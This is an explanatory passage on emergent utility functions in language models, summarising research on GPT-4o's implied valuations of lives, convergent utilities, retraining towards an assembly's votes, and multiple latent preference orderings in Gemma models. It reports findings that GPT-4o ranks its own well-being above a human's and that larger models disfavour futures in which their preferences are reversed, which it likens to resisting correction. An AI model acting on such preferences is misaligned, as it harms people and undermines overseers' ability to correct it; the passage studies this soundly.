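If training does produce a coherent utility function, learning from many people's judgements still results in a single function, one that nobody wrote down or approved. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o's choices implied trading roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ranked the model's own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The model's answers may contradict such preferences when someone asks about them directly.

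The annotators may have had little influence on this function. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar utilities, even when different companies trained them, and suggest that this is because the models share text from the first stage of training. If so, choosing a more representative group of annotators might not change the function much, and a user who disliked one assistant's values would find similar values in its competitors.

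Larger models were also less favourable to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, especially when those preferences were strong. This resembles the reason a fixed objective gives an agent to resist correction. Mazeika and colleagues add that this finding doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes. The results on incentives are another reason not to assume that a model will act on what it ranks highly.

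Developers can deliberately change such a function once they have measured it. Mazeika and colleagues had a language model play the members of a citizens' assembly, with six simulated citizens voting on each pair of outcomes. They then trained a small Llama model to match the votes, and its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Buchanan and Foster trained a model towards a β of 0.0045 and measured 0.00456 on portfolios it had not seen. Both methods require somebody to choose the target, such as an investor deciding how much risk she wants or an assembly voting on the value of lives.

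### If there are several orderings

If a model switches between orderings, it may apply different priorities to the same question when two users ask it, or when one user asks it twice. In the medicine case, an assistant that had absorbed the three groups' rankings in proportion to their size would choose the direct answer over the warning 65% of the time, and the warning otherwise. Developers who looked only at the average would see an assistant that favours direct answers.

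Nobody set the probabilities, and the orderings need not belong to any group of people, so this may not represent disagreement fairly, even though it resembles choosing answers by lottery. In the Moral Machine data, the most common human ordering protects children and pregnant women, and the second most common protects doctors, executives and others of high status. Gemma 4's single ordering resembles the first and leaves out the second. Gemma 3 has about two orderings, and neither matches either human ordering. Under one of them, the model saves a pregnant woman but sacrifices a child in a pushchair.

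Averages can also mislead developers who compare models. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* gives examples of two models whose overall rankings are similar although some of their separate orderings disagree. A developer who checked only the overall ranking before replacing one with the other could unknowingly change what the model tells some users. To catch this, she would have to ask each question many times and look at how the answers vary together, then decide which variations reflect a reasonable difference in values and which, like the two positions of Denver, are mistakes to correct.
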